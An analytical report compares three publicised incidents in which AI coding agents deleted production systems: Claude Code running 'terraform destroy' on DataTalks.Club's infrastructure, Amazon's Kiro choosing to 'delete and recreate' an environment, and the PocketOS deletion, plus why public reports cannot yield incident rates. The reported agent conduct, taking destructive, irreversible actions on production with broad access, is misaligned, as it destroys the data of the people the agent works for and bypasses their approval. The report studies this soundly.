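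The evidence that an agent acted is Grigorev's own account, which includes messages he quotes from the session. Just before the last command, Claude Code wrote that since Terraform had created the resources, removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". This message is better evidence than the PocketOS confession because it came before the command. It also points to the error. The reasoning suited the duplicate resources, but by then the state file listed the production ones. The message may still omit other influences on the model.

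Grigorev's account differs somewhat in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He says there that he was running Claude Code in the mode that skips permission checks, and that he had told it not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. He also recalls thinking the suggestion to run `terraform destroy` made sense. According to the interview's summary, he approved the command, but in his article he says only that he didn't stop it.

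An employer assigning blame would care whether the user agreed to the agent's action or merely failed to object. The transcript would contain any reply the user typed. Claude Code's telemetry would help less, because in a mode that skips approvals it attributes the decision to configuration in both cases.

Grigorev takes responsibility for the deletion. He says the agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, and he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that is only part of the explanation. The missing state file caused the duplicates, but Terraform could delete production only after the file was restored.

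### Amazon and Kiro

The Amazon incident has the least first-hand evidence. On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an agent had caused an outage at AWS. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, published by The Decoder, gives the report's claims and Amazon's responses. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

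Amazon published a reply that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". The table compares the newspaper's claims with Amazon's statements in that post and to journalists.

| Point | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A role was misconfigured |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as their operators | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
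| Approval | No second person had to approve the change | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Extent | 13 hours | One service in one region, with no customer inquiries |

The two explanations are compatible, because the environment would have survived if Kiro had had a narrower role or had made a different choice. In its post, Amazon neither denies that Kiro chose the deletion nor says how long the outage lasted. The newspaper's account supports Amazon's point about the permissions, which were broad enough for the deletion to succeed. Amazon's main remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, would make sense under either explanation.

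Engineers can configure which actions Kiro takes without asking, so Amazon's remark about the default doesn't show what happened in December. Kiro's session record and settings would show whether anyone approved the deletion. The role's permissions at the time would show whether the role had more access than Amazon intended. According to the newspaper, Amazon wrote an internal postmortem, which presumably covers both questions.

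Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. That may be true, but an agent could still have made the mistake more likely. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent with AI tools. To test this, a company would have to compare mistakes per change for agents and for people, which it can do only if its records separate the two.

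Suppose agents and people each make 10,000 changes, with 20 mistakes by agents and 10 by people. The agents' error rate is twice as high. If half of the agents' changes, including half of their mistakes, are recorded as people's, the log will show 10 mistakes in 5,000 changes for agents and 20 in 15,000 for people. The agents' rate will then look only one and a half times as high. If all of the agents' changes were recorded as people's, the company couldn't compare the two rates. Amazon has not published its figures or said how it separates agents' changes from people's.

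Amazon employees told the Financial Times that a second incident involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon first said that the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. Its post then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon has not said what happened, but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in the company.

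Details changed as the story spread. The Standard puts both outages in December, while The Decoder says only that they happened in recent months. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes at least two outages to Kiro and calls its changes unauthorised, but the newspaper's sources had linked the second incident to a different tool and said that engineers allowed Kiro to make its changes.

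### Comparing the three cases

| Question | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose access did the agent use? | A stored token that the founder had created | Almost certainly the founder's own AWS access | An engineer's permissions, by press accounts |
| What showed that an agent acted? | The founder's account and the command he quotes | The user's account and the agent's messages | Unnamed employees |
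| What is still unclear? | How the token came to have such wide access | Whether the user agreed to the command | How far the agent's choice was to blame |
| Which record would help most? | The record of the token's creation | The transcript | Kiro's session record and the role's permissions |

In all three cases, the production system accepted valid access and did what that access allowed. The public learned about the agents from people who already knew of them, and no account describes anyone discovering an agent from a production log. Someone at each company knew that an agent had been at work, whereas Ana's employer would have had to ask her.

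PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both recovered their data because their providers had kept copies that the customers couldn't see. The copies didn't help establish who had deleted the data. Tighter permissions or a separate role for the agent could have prevented all three deletions, as long as the agent couldn't reach a stronger credential.

### Why publicised incidents give no rate

An agent's mistake becomes a public incident only after several things have happened. Someone has to notice the damage, trace it to the agent and decide to publish:

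public cases = harmful actions × share noticed × share traced to an agent × share published

Three published incidents in a year could reflect very different numbers of harmful deletions by agents. Suppose agents carry out 1,000, and companies notice 500, trace 100 of those to an agent and publish 3. Now suppose agents carry out only 20, and companies notice 15, trace 12 and publish 3. Companies leave 400 noticed deletions untraced in the first example and only 3 in the second.

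Such a collection by definition omits agent actions that nobody attributed to an agent. If Ana's employer had assumed that she deleted the bucket, it would have recorded the case as human error. More press reports wouldn't fill this gap. They also wouldn't cover the harmless commands, such as lookups, that agents run under people's names every day, because journalists don't report on them.

Public cases are unusual in other ways too. A nine-second deletion with a written confession makes a better story than a wrong setting that someone quickly corrected. Crane invited reporters to contact him and said he had consulted lawyers, Railway and Amazon had products to defend, and Grigorev writes a newsletter about his work. These circumstances don't make their accounts false, but people without an audience or a grievance are less likely to publish.

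Public reports can also blame an agent wrongly. A customer called siriuswitje (2026) claimed in the title of a support thread on Railway's site that an AI agent had replaced a data volume. Railway's staff replied that the data was still on the volume, and that a service disruption on 19 May had corrupted the log the database uses to recover its changes. Railway had an interest in the answer because the disruption was on its service, but a tally based on thread titles would have counted this as a deletion by an agent.

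Incident databases have the same problems because they depend on published reports. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* handles the uncertainty better than the OECD's entries by saying that the agent "reportedly" deleted PocketOS's data. Such wording helps readers judge a single case, but they still can't calculate an incident rate without knowing about unreported cases and the total number of agent sessions.

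A company could sample its own logs to estimate what share of the production deletions logged under developers' names came from agents. Suppose it picks 400 of these deletions at random and matches each one with laptop records. If agents made 60 of them, the estimate is 15 percent, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The estimate would apply only to that company and period, and deletions without surviving laptop records would have to count as unknown.
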